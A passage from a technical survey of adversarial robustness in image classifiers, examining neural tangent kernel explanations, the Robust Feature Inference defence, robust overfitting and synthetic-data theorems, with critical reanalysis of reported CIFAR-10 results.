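The guaranteed protection is therefore proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. In the two-point example with a linear kernel, the formula gives 0.71 and 0.22, the exact distances to the boundary. However, the guarantee covers only training images, and Tsilivis and Kempe measured robustness on held-out images.

### A defence that drops fragile directions

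Robust Feature Inference is also the name of the defence that Singh and colleagues built on this idea. It changes a network after training and does not make it slower. Although the idea is close to the removal test, the defence uses the activations of the last hidden layer instead of the tangent kernel. Let $\phi(x)$ now stand for those activations, and let $\beta_c$ be the weights that turn them into a score for class $c$. The method has four steps:

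1. Compute the matrix $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_j\phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top$ from the training images, and find its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.
2. For each class, give every eigenvector the score $\lambda_i(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$.
3. Keep the $K$ eigenvectors with the highest scores for each class, and pool them. Singh and colleagues usually set $K$ to the number of classes.
4. Project the weights $\beta_c$ onto the eigenvectors that remain.

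The score comes from a theorem that gives a lower bound on a feature's correlation with the label when the input is attacked. The bound has two terms, the correlation on clean data and a penalty for the attack. For projections, the penalty is the same whichever eigenvectors one keeps, so maximizing the bound means choosing the eigenvectors with the highest clean correlation. Singh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the most robust directions are then also the most informative. But it also means that the score measures only usefulness, so a useful direction gets a high score even if an attacker can easily reverse it.

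They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The robust accuracies below are accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack that has a budget of 8/255 and is computed against the network being tested.

| Training | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Robust accuracy, before | Robust accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.28% | 88.53% | 1.02% | 4.35% |
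| Standard, robustified images | 78.69% | 78.75% | 1.30% | 7.01% |
| Adversarial, original images | 83.53% | 83.22% | 42.20% | 43.29% |

The standard network lost almost seven points of clean accuracy and still misclassified more than 95% of the attacked images. This result and the removal test both show that choosing among a standard model's features does little to make it robust. The adversarially trained network gained about one point of robust accuracy and lost almost no clean accuracy. When Singh and colleagues applied the same projection to an earlier layer of that network, its robust accuracy fell to 36.06%.

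Another test by Singh and colleagues casts doubt on the PGD figures. They computed perturbations on the modified networks and applied them to the original ones. These perturbations reduced the original adversarially trained network's accuracy to 34.80%, compared with 42.20% under PGD run directly on that network. The accuracy of another network, trained with a different attack loss, fell from 40% to 4%. Singh and colleagues present this as a sign that the modified network is stronger. The results also show that direct PGD missed many adversarial examples for the original networks, and it may have missed some for the modified networks too.

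AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, is a better test. Singh and colleagues applied their defence to a larger CIFAR-10 network that Yair Carmon and colleagues had trained adversarially with extra data. The defence hardly changed the network's clean accuracy and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72%. Two competing defences, which make predictions two and eight times slower, lowered it to 57.23% and 58.70%.

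The 60.72% figure is hard to reconcile with the others in the same table. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every attack in the suite, so accuracy under AutoAttack should not be higher than accuracy under any single attack. But the defended network's accuracy was only 60.21% under one of those attacks run alone. Unless that run used a different version of the attack, the true gain is at most 0.7 points.

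Independent evidence on the defence is scarce, and the Technical University of Munich's catalogue entry for *Robust Feature Inference* lists a single citation. Defences that do well under AutoAttack can still fail against stronger attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an attack that reduced another defence's accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10. That defence had hidden the gradients that attacks need. Robust Feature Inference leaves them available because it changes only the weights of the last layer, so such a large drop is less likely, but a slightly better attack could still erase its gain of about one point.

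## How adversarial training changes the kernel

Adversarial training makes a network far more robust than selecting features from a standard model does, which is hard to explain if the kernel is fixed. In the infinite-width limit, standard and adversarial training share the same neural tangent kernel, so they can differ only in how they weight its features. But networks of ordinary size leave the lazy regime, and their kernels change during training.

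Researchers can track how the kernel changes by computing the empirical NTK on a batch of images after each epoch. In adversarial training the images change too, because the attack computes new perturbations from the current weights. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore compute the kernel on the perturbed images, so their measurements combine the effects of new weights and new perturbations.

They used three measures. The first is the rotation between two Gram matrices $A$ and $B$:

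$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(AB^\top)}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is written as one long vector, so $d$ is zero if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. The second measure is the Frobenius norm, which measures how much the kernel has grown. The third is the share of the spectrum in the 20 largest eigenvalues, $\sum_{i\le 20}\lambda_i^2\big/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$.

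For example, suppose each of two images has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, and training raises the 0.5 to 0.9. The rotation is 0.036, an angle of 15 degrees, and the kernel's norm rises from 1.58 to 1.90. The eigenvalues change from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.9 and 0.1, so the larger one's share of the sum of squared eigenvalues rises from 90% to 99.7%.

### Earlier settling and less growth

Tsilivis and Kempe trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and no data augmentation. For adversarial training, they used 20 steps of PGD, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

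In both standard and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. It rotated further under adversarial training, but almost stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. Under standard training it kept growing until much later, and on CIFAR-10 its norm ended up orders of magnitude larger. The top 20 eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the spectrum under adversarial training.

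In the fixed kernels of the previous section, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Tsilivis and Kempe infer that adversarial training finds new robust features early and makes the network depend on them more. This is plausible, but they measured the robustness of individual features only for fixed kernels, not for adversarially trained ones.

A feature with a large eigenvalue also does not necessarily have more influence on the final prediction. The network learns it sooner, but the eigenvalue cancels out of the predictions on the training images by the end of training. Concentration in the largest eigenvalues therefore matters most if training stops before the network has learned the features with small eigenvalues.

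The difference in norm is harder to interpret. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust model should assign similarity between images more conservatively. But multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten multiplies its tangent kernel by a hundred without changing any classifications, so a small norm alone does not indicate robustness.

The change in the kernel also depends on the type of attack. When Tsilivis and Kempe trained on MNIST against one-step FGSM attacks, the share of the top eigenvalues fell below its level in standard training. They think this is related to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness.

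If the kernel hardly changes after the first epochs, freezing it then should do little harm. Tsilivis and Kempe froze the kernel of their CIFAR-10 network by replacing the network with its first-order approximation at the start of training, after 25 epochs, or after 50 epochs, and then continued adversarial training. Training seemed to stagnate, though it did not collapse, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they froze the kernel.

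### Robustness from a frozen kernel

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, used freezing to separate the kernel from everything else that a network learns. They trained ResNet-18 networks in two stages:

1. They trained the whole network for up to 100 epochs, using either standard or adversarial training.
2. They froze the kernel and trained for another 100 epochs, in most experiments on unaltered images.

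To freeze the kernel at weights $\theta_t$, they replaced the network with its first-order approximation around those weights. In the version they call centred training, they also removed the network's own output, which leaves

$$f(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)^\top(\theta-\theta_t).$$

At the start of the second stage, this model outputs zero for every image. It keeps only the first stage's gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)$, which define the kernel. If the second stage uses only unaltered images and the trained model is still robust, the robustness must come from the kernel.

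The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. The robust accuracies are accuracies under PGD.

| Source of the frozen kernel | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Standard | 34.11% | 0.00% |
| Untrained network | Adversarial | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| Standard training | Standard | 85.06% | 41.41% |
| Standard training | Adversarial | 84.85% | 76.15% |
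| Adversarial training | Standard | 79.65% | 55.46% |
| Adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.23% | 57.50% |
| None (ordinary adversarial training) | None | 81.58% | 51.77% |

The model reached 55.46% robust accuracy with a kernel from adversarial training, even though its second stage used no adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial training achieved slightly less, and adding adversarial examples to the second stage raised the model's robust accuracy by only two percentage points. The same standard second stage gave no robustness with the kernel of an untrained network, so the difference must come from how adversarial training changed the kernel.

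The result also held at a budget of 8/255, where robust accuracy was 49.15% with the frozen kernel and 35.80% with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 27.35% with the frozen kernel and 24.42% with ordinary adversarial training.

Much of the useful change in the kernel happens early. Loo and colleagues tracked the kernel on 500 training images and found that it came close to its final state within 30 epochs, under both standard and adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a kernel from ten epochs of adversarial training gave 62.09% robust accuracy after a second stage of standard training, higher than the kernel from 100 epochs gave.

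This gain required freezing the kernel. Loo and colleagues took the same ten-epoch networks, subtracted their outputs as before, and continued with standard training without freezing the kernel. Robust accuracy was about 45%, although the kernel rotated by only 0.014 at a low learning rate and 0.029 at a higher one.

For an untrained network, images whose gradients align with the kernel's top four eigenvectors looked like noise. After standard training, such images showed some edges but were mostly uninterpretable, and after adversarial training they clearly resembled different classes. This fits the idea that adversarial training puts robust features at the top of the spectrum, but the images' appearance doesn't measure how robust those features are.

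### The puzzle of the standard kernel

The kernel from standard training gave 41.41% robust accuracy, although the network it came from had almost none. Loo and colleagues attribute this gap to when the kernel becomes robust. At each moment in training, the network's output changes in proportion to the current kernel and the remaining training errors, and the final function is the sum of these changes. Early on, the errors are large and the kernel is not yet robust. By the time the kernel has improved, the errors are almost zero, so the better kernel contributes little. Centred training discards the early contributions and fits the labels again with the late kernel.

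Two of their measurements support this account. When they kept the network's own output in the second stage, the part added after epoch 30 was very small by comparison. Adversarial examples against a fully trained standard network also resemble those of its early kernels more than those of its final kernel, judging by how well attacks transfer.

Adversarial examples computed from the kernel of an untrained network did not transfer to fully trained networks. This suggests that the closed-form attack of Tsilivis and Kempe, which works on very wide networks trained with small learning rates, would fail on practical networks because their kernels change during training.

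Loo and colleagues got the 76.15% in the table by adversarially training a linear model on a kernel from standard training. This is 24 points higher than the result of ordinary adversarial training, and they have no clear explanation for it. They suggest that learning the overall structure of the task before the fine detail may help, or that training only a linear model avoids some of the instability of adversarial training.

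PGD may also have missed some adversarial examples. Loo and colleagues point out that it was designed to attack ordinary networks and is unproven against frozen ones. It did work against one frozen model, reducing the accuracy of the model built on an untrained kernel to 0%. But a stronger attack could lower the other figures, perhaps by different amounts. The 41.41% figure is also uncertain because it varied by almost ten points between runs.

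### A second phase of change

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked the kernel over a longer training run. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150, a common schedule in adversarial training. They compared standard training with three kinds of adversarial training at a budget of 8/255: FGSM, PGD, and TE, a variant that avoids losing robustness late in training.

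Li and colleagues confirmed that the kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, then found that it stayed almost constant only until the learning rate fell at epoch 100. It then changed sharply again and kept changing until training ended. Tsilivis and Kempe used a fixed learning rate, so they could not have seen this second phase. Li and colleagues do not explain why it happens.

They also correct a claim about effective rank, which measures how evenly a kernel spreads its weight over its eigenvectors. With $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, it is

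$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

which equals 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and $n$ if all $n$ eigenvalues are equal. Loo and colleagues found a higher effective rank under adversarial training. Li and colleagues found the same during the first 100 epochs, but afterwards the value was similar for standard training, FGSM and PGD, and lower for TE. Effective rank is therefore not a reliable sign of robustness.

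Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training concentrates the spectrum in the top 20 eigenvalues. This is compatible with a higher effective rank, because their measure squares the eigenvalues and so gives small ones almost no weight. For example, a kernel with 30 equal eigenvalues has an effective rank of 30 and a top-20 share of 67%. Both figures are higher for a kernel with 20 eigenvalues of 1 and 480 of 0.05, which has an effective rank of about 225 and a top-20 share of 94%.

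The two studies of ResNet-18 disagree about how soon adversarial training leads to a different kernel from standard training. Loo and colleagues report that this happens quickly, while Li and colleagues report that all their training methods led to the same kernel in the first phase and to different ones only after the learning rate fell. The disagreement may partly be one of degree, since Loo and colleagues also found signs that the standard and adversarial kernels are closer to each other than to the kernel of an untrained network.

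If the early kernels are interchangeable, the early epochs do not need adversarial examples. Li and colleagues tested this by starting with standard training and switching to TE later.

| Epochs of standard training before TE | Training time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 s | 81.93% | 50.50% |
| 100 | 11,500 s | 81.23% | 49.02% |
| 140 | 8,900 s | 81.43% | 47.20% |
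| 160 | 7,600 s | 78.27% | 43.22% |

Using standard training for the first 100 epochs lowered robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. Because AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD, this is good evidence that a kernel from standard training is a useful starting point for a robust network. It does not confirm the 76.15% that Loo and colleagues reported, because the kernel in this experiment could still change after the switch to adversarial training.

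Li and colleagues also studied the catastrophic overfitting that occurs with FGSM training. On adversarial examples, an FGSM-trained network's kernel was more like a standard network's than a robust network's. They suspect that one-step attacks add patterns that predict labels on the training images but not on new ones. Adding different random noise to each training image prevented catastrophic overfitting, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

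### Why long adversarial training loses robustness

Even with PGD, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. Rice et al. (2020) called this robust overfitting. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) explains it using a kernel that stays fixed during training.

Their theory replaces the perturbation budget with an attack that follows the gradient of the loss for a set time $S$. A rate $\eta_i(t)$ controls how strong the attack on training image $i$ is at training time $t$. They also simplify the network by treating its output as linear in both the weights and the pixels. With the squared error as the loss, the attack then multiplies the network's existing error on image $i$ by

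$$a_i(t)=e^{\kappa_i\,\eta_i(t)\,S},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the pixels. The factor is never less than 1. Training on the attacked images therefore works like standard training in which each image has its own learning rate. For a network that starts at zero, Fu and Wang obtain

$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\big)\,Y,$$

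where $\Xi(t)$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\int_0^t a_i(\tau)\,d\tau$. In standard training, every entry would simply be $t$.

As training continues, all these entries grow without limit and the exponential vanishes, leaving $\Theta(x,X)^\top\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y$, the same function that standard training produces. Fu and Wang call this degeneration. In their theory, robustness comes from the network fitting different images at different speeds and disappears once it has fitted them all, so stopping training early preserves it.

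Suppose two training images have labels $+1$ and $-1$, and each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The attack doubles the error on the first image and leaves the error on the second unchanged. At $t=2$, standard training gives outputs of $0.63$ and $-0.63$, while adversarial training gives $0.85$ and $-0.62$. At $t=10$, the outputs of both methods are within 0.01 of the labels, and their predictions for new images are almost the same.

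The proof of the formula has a gap because it merges the exponentials from different moments of training into one, which is valid only if the factors $a_i(t)$ stay in fixed proportion to each other. The limit does not depend on this step. The prediction is always a weighted sum of similarities to the training images, and only one set of weights fits every label. Because the factors never fall below 1, training drives every error to zero and ends at those weights. This argument also removes the need for Fu and Wang's assumption of small perturbations, at least within their simplified model.

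A more serious problem is that the modeled attack can only enlarge an error the network already makes, so it has no effect on an image the network fits exactly. A real attack often succeeds on such an image, because a small change to the pixels can move the output away from the label. Real adversarial training therefore still has errors to correct after the network has fitted the unaltered images, and it may reach a different solution from standard training.

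Fu and Wang also turned the formula into a training method, Adv-NTK, which tunes the diagonal entries of $\Xi$ to lower the loss on attacked validation images. They compared it with the plain kernel and adversarially trained finite networks on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Architecture and budget | Plain kernel | Adv-NTK | Finite network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers, 4/255 | 9.93% | 27.35% | 30.64% |
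| Fully connected, 5 layers, 4/255 | 16.24% | 29.04% | 28.70% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers, 4/255 | 24.43% | 30.91% | 10.00% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers, 8/255 | 1.31% | 26.79% | 12.62% |

All figures are robust accuracies under PGD. The ten-layer network's 10.00% is no better than guessing, so adversarial training failed there and the comparison means little. The other rows show that a fixed kernel can be made partly robust by changing how strongly it fits each training image. Loo and colleagues gained almost no robustness from adversarial training on the kernel of an untrained ResNet-18, so the result depends on the kernel or the training method.

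Adv-NTK often matched or beat the finite networks at the end of their training, but not at their best point during training. Fu and Wang suspect that the finite networks gain extra robustness because they are not linear in their weights. Given the results of Loo and colleagues, changes in the kernel are a plausible explanation for this gain.

Li and Li (2025) offer a competing explanation in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, one that allows the features to change. They start from the observation that adversarially trained networks can be robust on their training images and much less robust on new ones. Degeneration does not predict this, because a network that had become a standard one would normally be vulnerable on its training images too. For a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data, Li and Li prove that adversarial training goes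 through three phases and ends in what they call robust memorization. Their theory better fits the gap in robustness between training and test images, but it covers only a shallow network, while Fu and Wang's applies to fully connected networks of any depth.

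## Data built with known robust and non-robust features

Theorists also study synthetic data so that they don't have to infer which features a network has learned. They put known features into every input, choose a network simple enough to analyse, and prove how much of each feature ends up in the weights. Ilyas and colleagues did this for a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes. With neural networks, theorists can also study how the architecture and the course of training affect whether the network learns a robust feature or a non-robust one. These theorems hold only for the synthetic data, which may not resemble photographs.

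### One bright or dark pixel

The simplest construction has two images, each with $d$ pixels. One has a single pixel of value 1 on a background of 0, and the other has a single pixel of value $-1$ on the same background. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell the two images apart and measured the smallest change that fooled each network. Fooling a fully connected network took a change of length close to 1, which is about enough to turn the bright pixel into background. Fooling a convolutional network took a change of only about $1/\sqrt d$, so it was easier to attack on larger images.

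The convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and averages the results over the whole image. It is shift-invariant, meaning its output stays the same when the image slides sideways and wraps around at the edge.

The neural tangent kernels of the two networks explain the difference. For a fully connected two-layer ReLU network that trains both layers, the kernel is

$$k(z,x)=\frac1\pi\Big(2\,z^\top x\,(\pi-\varphi)+\|z\|\,\|x\|\sin\varphi\Big),$$

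where $\varphi$ is the angle between the inputs. If the training images are $x$ and $-x$, their similarity to each other is zero, and the terms that contain the angle cancel in the prediction:

$$f(z)=\frac{k(z,x)-k(z,-x)}{2\|x\|^2}=\frac{z^\top x}{\|x\|^2}.$$

For the image with the bright pixel, $f(z)$ is simply the value of that pixel, so an attacker has to lower it by 1.

The convolutional kernel averages $k$ over all pairs of patches, one from each image. If a patch has $q$ pixels, the same cancellation in every pair gives

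$$K(z,x)-K(z,-x)=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

The prediction now depends only on the sum of the pixels, or equivalently on average brightness. An attacker can lower the sum from 1 to 0 by subtracting $1/d$ from every pixel, a change of length $1/\sqrt d$. In an image with 784 pixels, each pixel changes by 0.0013 and the length is 0.036.

The theorem assumes that the Gram matrix is invertible, which means that the pixels of $x$ must not sum to zero. Otherwise, the kernel could not distinguish $x$ from $-x$. Singla and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier giving all shifts of an image the same label can separate images only by average brightness. For the two dot images, this reduces the gap between the classes from 2 to $2/\sqrt d$.

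A classifier can be shift-invariant without being this fragile. For example, the sign of the sum of the largest and smallest pixel values is shift-invariant and classifies both images correctly. The smallest change that fools this rule halves the bright pixel and darkens another pixel by the same amount, which is a change of length 0.71 regardless of image size. The convolutional kernel is fragile because it averages over the image before classifying it.

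Singla and colleagues also tested real images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant ones with similar clean accuracy. In the most controlled test, they used MNIST to train convolutional networks that differed only in padding, the border that lets the filters slide across the image. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust. The network without padding was fully connected because its filters covered the whole image. It gave a digit the same label after a random shift only 18% of the time, compared with 98% for the network with the most padding.

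Comparisons of larger networks are harder to interpret. AlexNet, an early image network, is less shift-invariant and more robust on ImageNet than its successors, but it differs from them in many other ways.

On some data, shift invariance helps. Singla and colleagues built one artificial data set from sine and cosine waves, whose shifts are just mixtures of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, and another from random perpendicular vectors, whose shifts point in many new directions. With 50 inputs per class, the average lengths of the smallest successful attacks were:

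| Data | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Random perpendicular vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Sine and cosine waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

They tentatively conclude that shift invariance harms robustness when the shifted copies add new directions to the data and so narrow the gap between the classes.

### Dense mixtures in the learned weights

The two dot images are too simple to show how a network chooses among many features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study data in which each input combines a few patterns from a large collection:

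$$x=\sum_{j=1}^d z_j M_j+\xi.$$

The patterns $M_j$ are perpendicular and have length 1, $z_j$ is the strength of pattern $j$, and $\xi$ is noise. In any input, only about $k$ of the $d$ strengths are non-zero, where $k$ is below $\sqrt d$. Each non-zero strength has size at least $1/\sqrt k$. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^*_j z_j$, where the fixed weights $w^*_j$ all have similar sizes.

Without noise, a linear classifier can get every label right by adding up all $d$ patterns with these weights. An attacker can defeat it with a small change to every pattern, of total length of order $1/\sqrt d$. A more robust rule ignores any pattern weaker than $1/(2\sqrt k)$. The attacker then has to push absent patterns over this threshold, and the rule withstands changes almost as long as $1/\sqrt k$. If $d=10{,}000$, $k=28$ and all unstated constants are 1, these lengths are 0.01 and 0.19.

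A two-layer ReLU network can represent the threshold rule, because a hidden unit with a bias outputs zero until its input is large enough. Standard training does not find this rule. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that many hidden units end up with weights that are, up to constants,

$$w_i\approx M_j+\frac kd\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}.$$

The first term is a single pattern and is robust. The second is called a dense mixture because it contains a trace of every other pattern. An ordinary input contains few patterns, so the mixture hardly responds to it. An attack along $\sum_j w^*_jM_j$ contains all of them, so the mixture responds about $\sqrt d$ times as strongly as it does to an ordinary input of the same length, or 100 times in the example.

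The attack also shifts all $k$ active hidden units at once. An attack of length $1/\sqrt k$ shifts each unit by roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$, for a total of roughly $k^{1.5}/\sqrt d$. In the example this total is 1.5, enough to reverse an output of size 1.

Gradient descent creates the mixture by adding to each hidden unit whatever correlates with the label on the inputs that activate that unit. The direction $\sum_j w^*_jM_j$ always has some positive correlation with the label, so each step adds a little more of it. Standard training does not remove the mixture afterwards, because the mixture does almost no harm on unaltered inputs.

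As $d$ grows, the trained network's clean accuracy approaches 100% and its robust accuracy approaches zero. This happens even with unlimited training data, so overfitting is not the cause. The attack direction does not depend on the random starting weights, which explains why attacks transfer between networks trained on this data.

Allen-Zhu and Li then prove that adversarial training with a one-step attack makes the network robust to every perturbation within the budget by removing the mixtures, which changes only a vanishing share of the weights' squared length. They call this feature purification, and argue that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor discards old ones. Tsilivis and Kempe, however, infer from changes in the kernel that it finds new robust features. The two views are partly about different objects, since a feature is a hidden unit's weight vector for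 Allen-Zhu and Li and a function derived from an eigenvector for Tsilivis and Kempe.

The dense direction fits the definition of a useful non-robust feature. It predicts every label correctly on its own when there is no noise. Strong noise makes it only weakly predictive, but the network still learns it.

The proof simplifies training by growing the biases on a schedule set by hand, keeping the output weights fixed, and starting adversarial training from a network that has already had standard training. Starting from a trained network seems harmless in practice. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a ResNet-34 reached 46.0% robust accuracy when adversarial training started this way and 45.7% when it started from random weights.

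Allen-Zhu and Li also measured how far adversarial training moves the weights of a ResNet-34. They froze the early layers, gave the later layers standard training and then adversarial training, and compared the weights before and after the adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%, while most weight vectors stayed close to their earlier directions. But the change was small partly because they stopped as soon as the network matched the accuracy of an earlier adversarially trained version, since longer training might have changed the weights too much.

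### A limit on the same network's kernel

A lazy network cannot purify its features, because its hidden weights barely change. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no choice of output function can make up for this on their data. Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel of the same network, with at most $d^C$ random hidden units for some constant $C>1$, and the easiest version of the data, which has no noise and has each pattern confined to a single pixel.

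For some small constant $c$, an attacker who can change each pixel by $d^{-c}$ reduces the accuracy of every function built from this kernel to about 50%, no better than guessing. The result holds for any $k$ between $d^{c/100}$ and $d^{0.5-c/100}$. Because it covers every function the kernel can produce, it applies to all training methods, including adversarial training. It also applies to polynomials of any fixed degree.

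The 50% comes from a symmetry in the data, where an input $z$ and its negative $-z$ have opposite labels. Allen-Zhu and Li show that one perturbation can give the kernel's output the same sign for both inputs, so it is wrong on at least one. But the adversarially trained network withstands changes of nearly $1/k^{1.75}$ per pixel, which is more than $d^{-c}$ if $k$ is small enough.

The theorem is uninformative for images of realistic size. The proof as written requires $c$ to be less than $1/200{,}000$, so the budget $d^{-c}$ stays above one half until $d$ has more than 60,000 digits. For any realistic $d$, the budget is almost 1, which would let an attacker erase nearly the whole input and defeat any classifier.

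It also does not cover every fixed kernel. If a kernel described each input by the strengths of the patterns that exceed the threshold, the threshold rule would be linear in that description, and a kernel machine could learn the rule. Loo and colleagues obtained robust models from kernels that they froze after adversarial training, so a fixed kernel can support robustness if it already contains suitable features.

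### Sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, invent data that looks more like photographs. Each image consists of patches, and each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$. Every patch contains one of the two, plus noise:

$$x_p=\alpha_p u_y+\xi_p\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p=\beta_p v_y+\xi_p.$$

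The robust feature $u_y$ appears in fewer patches than the non-robust feature $v_y$, but its strength $\alpha_p$ is much larger than $\beta_p$, the strength of $v_y$. In a photograph of a cat, the ears might fill a few patches while a faint texture covers all the others. The attacker's budget is about as large as $\beta_p$, which is enough to replace $v_y$ in a patch with another class's non-robust feature, but not enough to erase $u_y$.

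A network could classify this data almost perfectly using either type of feature alone. Li and Li prove that a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the non-robust features under standard training, which leaves it with clean accuracy close to 100% and robust accuracy close to zero. With adversarial training, the same network learns the robust features and becomes robust.

The early steps of training decide the outcome. Let $A$ and $B$ measure how much of $u_y$ and $v_y$ a hidden unit has learned. The activation function behaves like a cube for small inputs, so at first

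$$\Delta A\propto A^2\sum_p\alpha_p^3,\qquad \Delta B\propto B^2\sum_p\beta_p^3,$$

where each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature. The theorem assumes that the sum for the non-robust feature is much larger.

In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2 and 15 patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1, so the sums of cubed strengths are 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. $A$ (robust) and $B$ (non-robust) each grow faster as they get larger, so if they start out equal, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ becomes very large. The network then fits its training labels using the non-robust feature $v_y$, which leaves little error from which to learn the robust feature $u_y$.

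Adversarial training begins the same way. But once $B$ is large, the attack erases $v_y$ from the training images and $B$ stops growing. With the simulated budget of 1.2, the attack can only weaken the robust feature from 2 to 0.8, so $A$ continues to grow. Robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise.

Li and Li looked for the same behaviour on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used a ResNet-18 for MNIST and a larger network for the other two. They made two altered versions of each data set, following the matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. The "non-robust" version matched the activations of a standard network, and the "robust" version matched those of an adversarially trained one. They then tracked networks' accuracy on both versions during training.

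On all three data sets, networks with standard training did better on the non-robust version. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the robust version and limited it on the non-robust version. This is weak support for the theory. A standard network's activations also contain robust features, so another standard network should do well on images matched to them, whatever mix of features the two networks share. The test shows that the two kinds of training lead to different features, but not that standard training favors non-robust ones.

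### Which features a network learns first

Li and Li prove that their network learns the non-robust features first, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe found that the features with the largest eigenvalues, which a lazy network learns first, tend to be robust. The results might differ because Li and Li's network is not lazy and changes its hidden weights substantially.

But the tangent kernel of Li and Li's network also gives more weight to the non-robust features on their data. At the start of training, the gradient for a hidden unit contains $u_y$ in proportion to $\sum\alpha_p^3$ and $v_y$ in proportion to $\sum\beta_p^3$. The kernel multiplies two such gradients, so in the simulated data the robust and non-robust features contribute to the similarity of two images of the same class in the ratio $8^2$ to $15^2$, or 64 to 225. The non-robust feature therefore supplies 78% of that similarity before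 any training, and learning new hidden weights increases its lead.

The disagreement comes mainly from the data. A feature's early growth depends on its strength, the number of patches it covers, and the shape of the activation function. If the activation behaves like its input raised to the power $r$, the feature with the larger sum grows faster, where the sum is the number of patches times the strength to the power $r$. The table compares one robust patch with 15 non-robust patches of strength 1.

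| Power $r$ | Robust sum, strength 2 | Robust sum, strength 3 | Non-robust sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 15 |

Higher powers favour strong features over widespread ones. With power 3, which Li and Li use, raising the robust feature's strength from 2 to 3 reverses the order. With power 1, the network adds up the patches. The shift-invariant kernel adds up pixels in the same way, so a change of 0.0013 in every pixel can cancel a bright dot.

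Li and Li assume that robust features are sparse, but those that Tsilivis and Kempe found at the top of the spectrum included an image's dominant colour and horizontal edges. These are strong and can cover much of a photograph, so their sums are large for any power. A cat's ears fit Li and Li's assumption better. A network can therefore learn some of a photograph's robust features before its faint textures and others after them.

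In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the network learns the robust part first, even though its hidden weights change a great deal. Each hidden unit aligns with one pattern while accuracy is still around 50%, and the dense mixture builds up later as the loss falls. This order depends on sparsity and on the biases, which keep a hidden unit inactive on most inputs that lack its pattern.

Eigenvalues cannot explain this order. The patterns all have about the same variance, so a linear kernel has nearly equal eigenvalues in every direction, including the fragile one. Because the labels depend on the fragile direction, a linear kernel starts to learn it at the first step.

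For photographs, the kernel measurements are better evidence about the order in which features are learned than Li and Li's test, because Tsilivis and Kempe attacked each feature separately instead of classifying it by the network it came from. The measurements suggest that robust features tend to be learned first, with some exceptions, but they cover only kernels that stay fixed. Nobody has yet made the same measurements for a deep network whose kernel changes during training.

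## When an NTK network stops training, and what that does to its robustness

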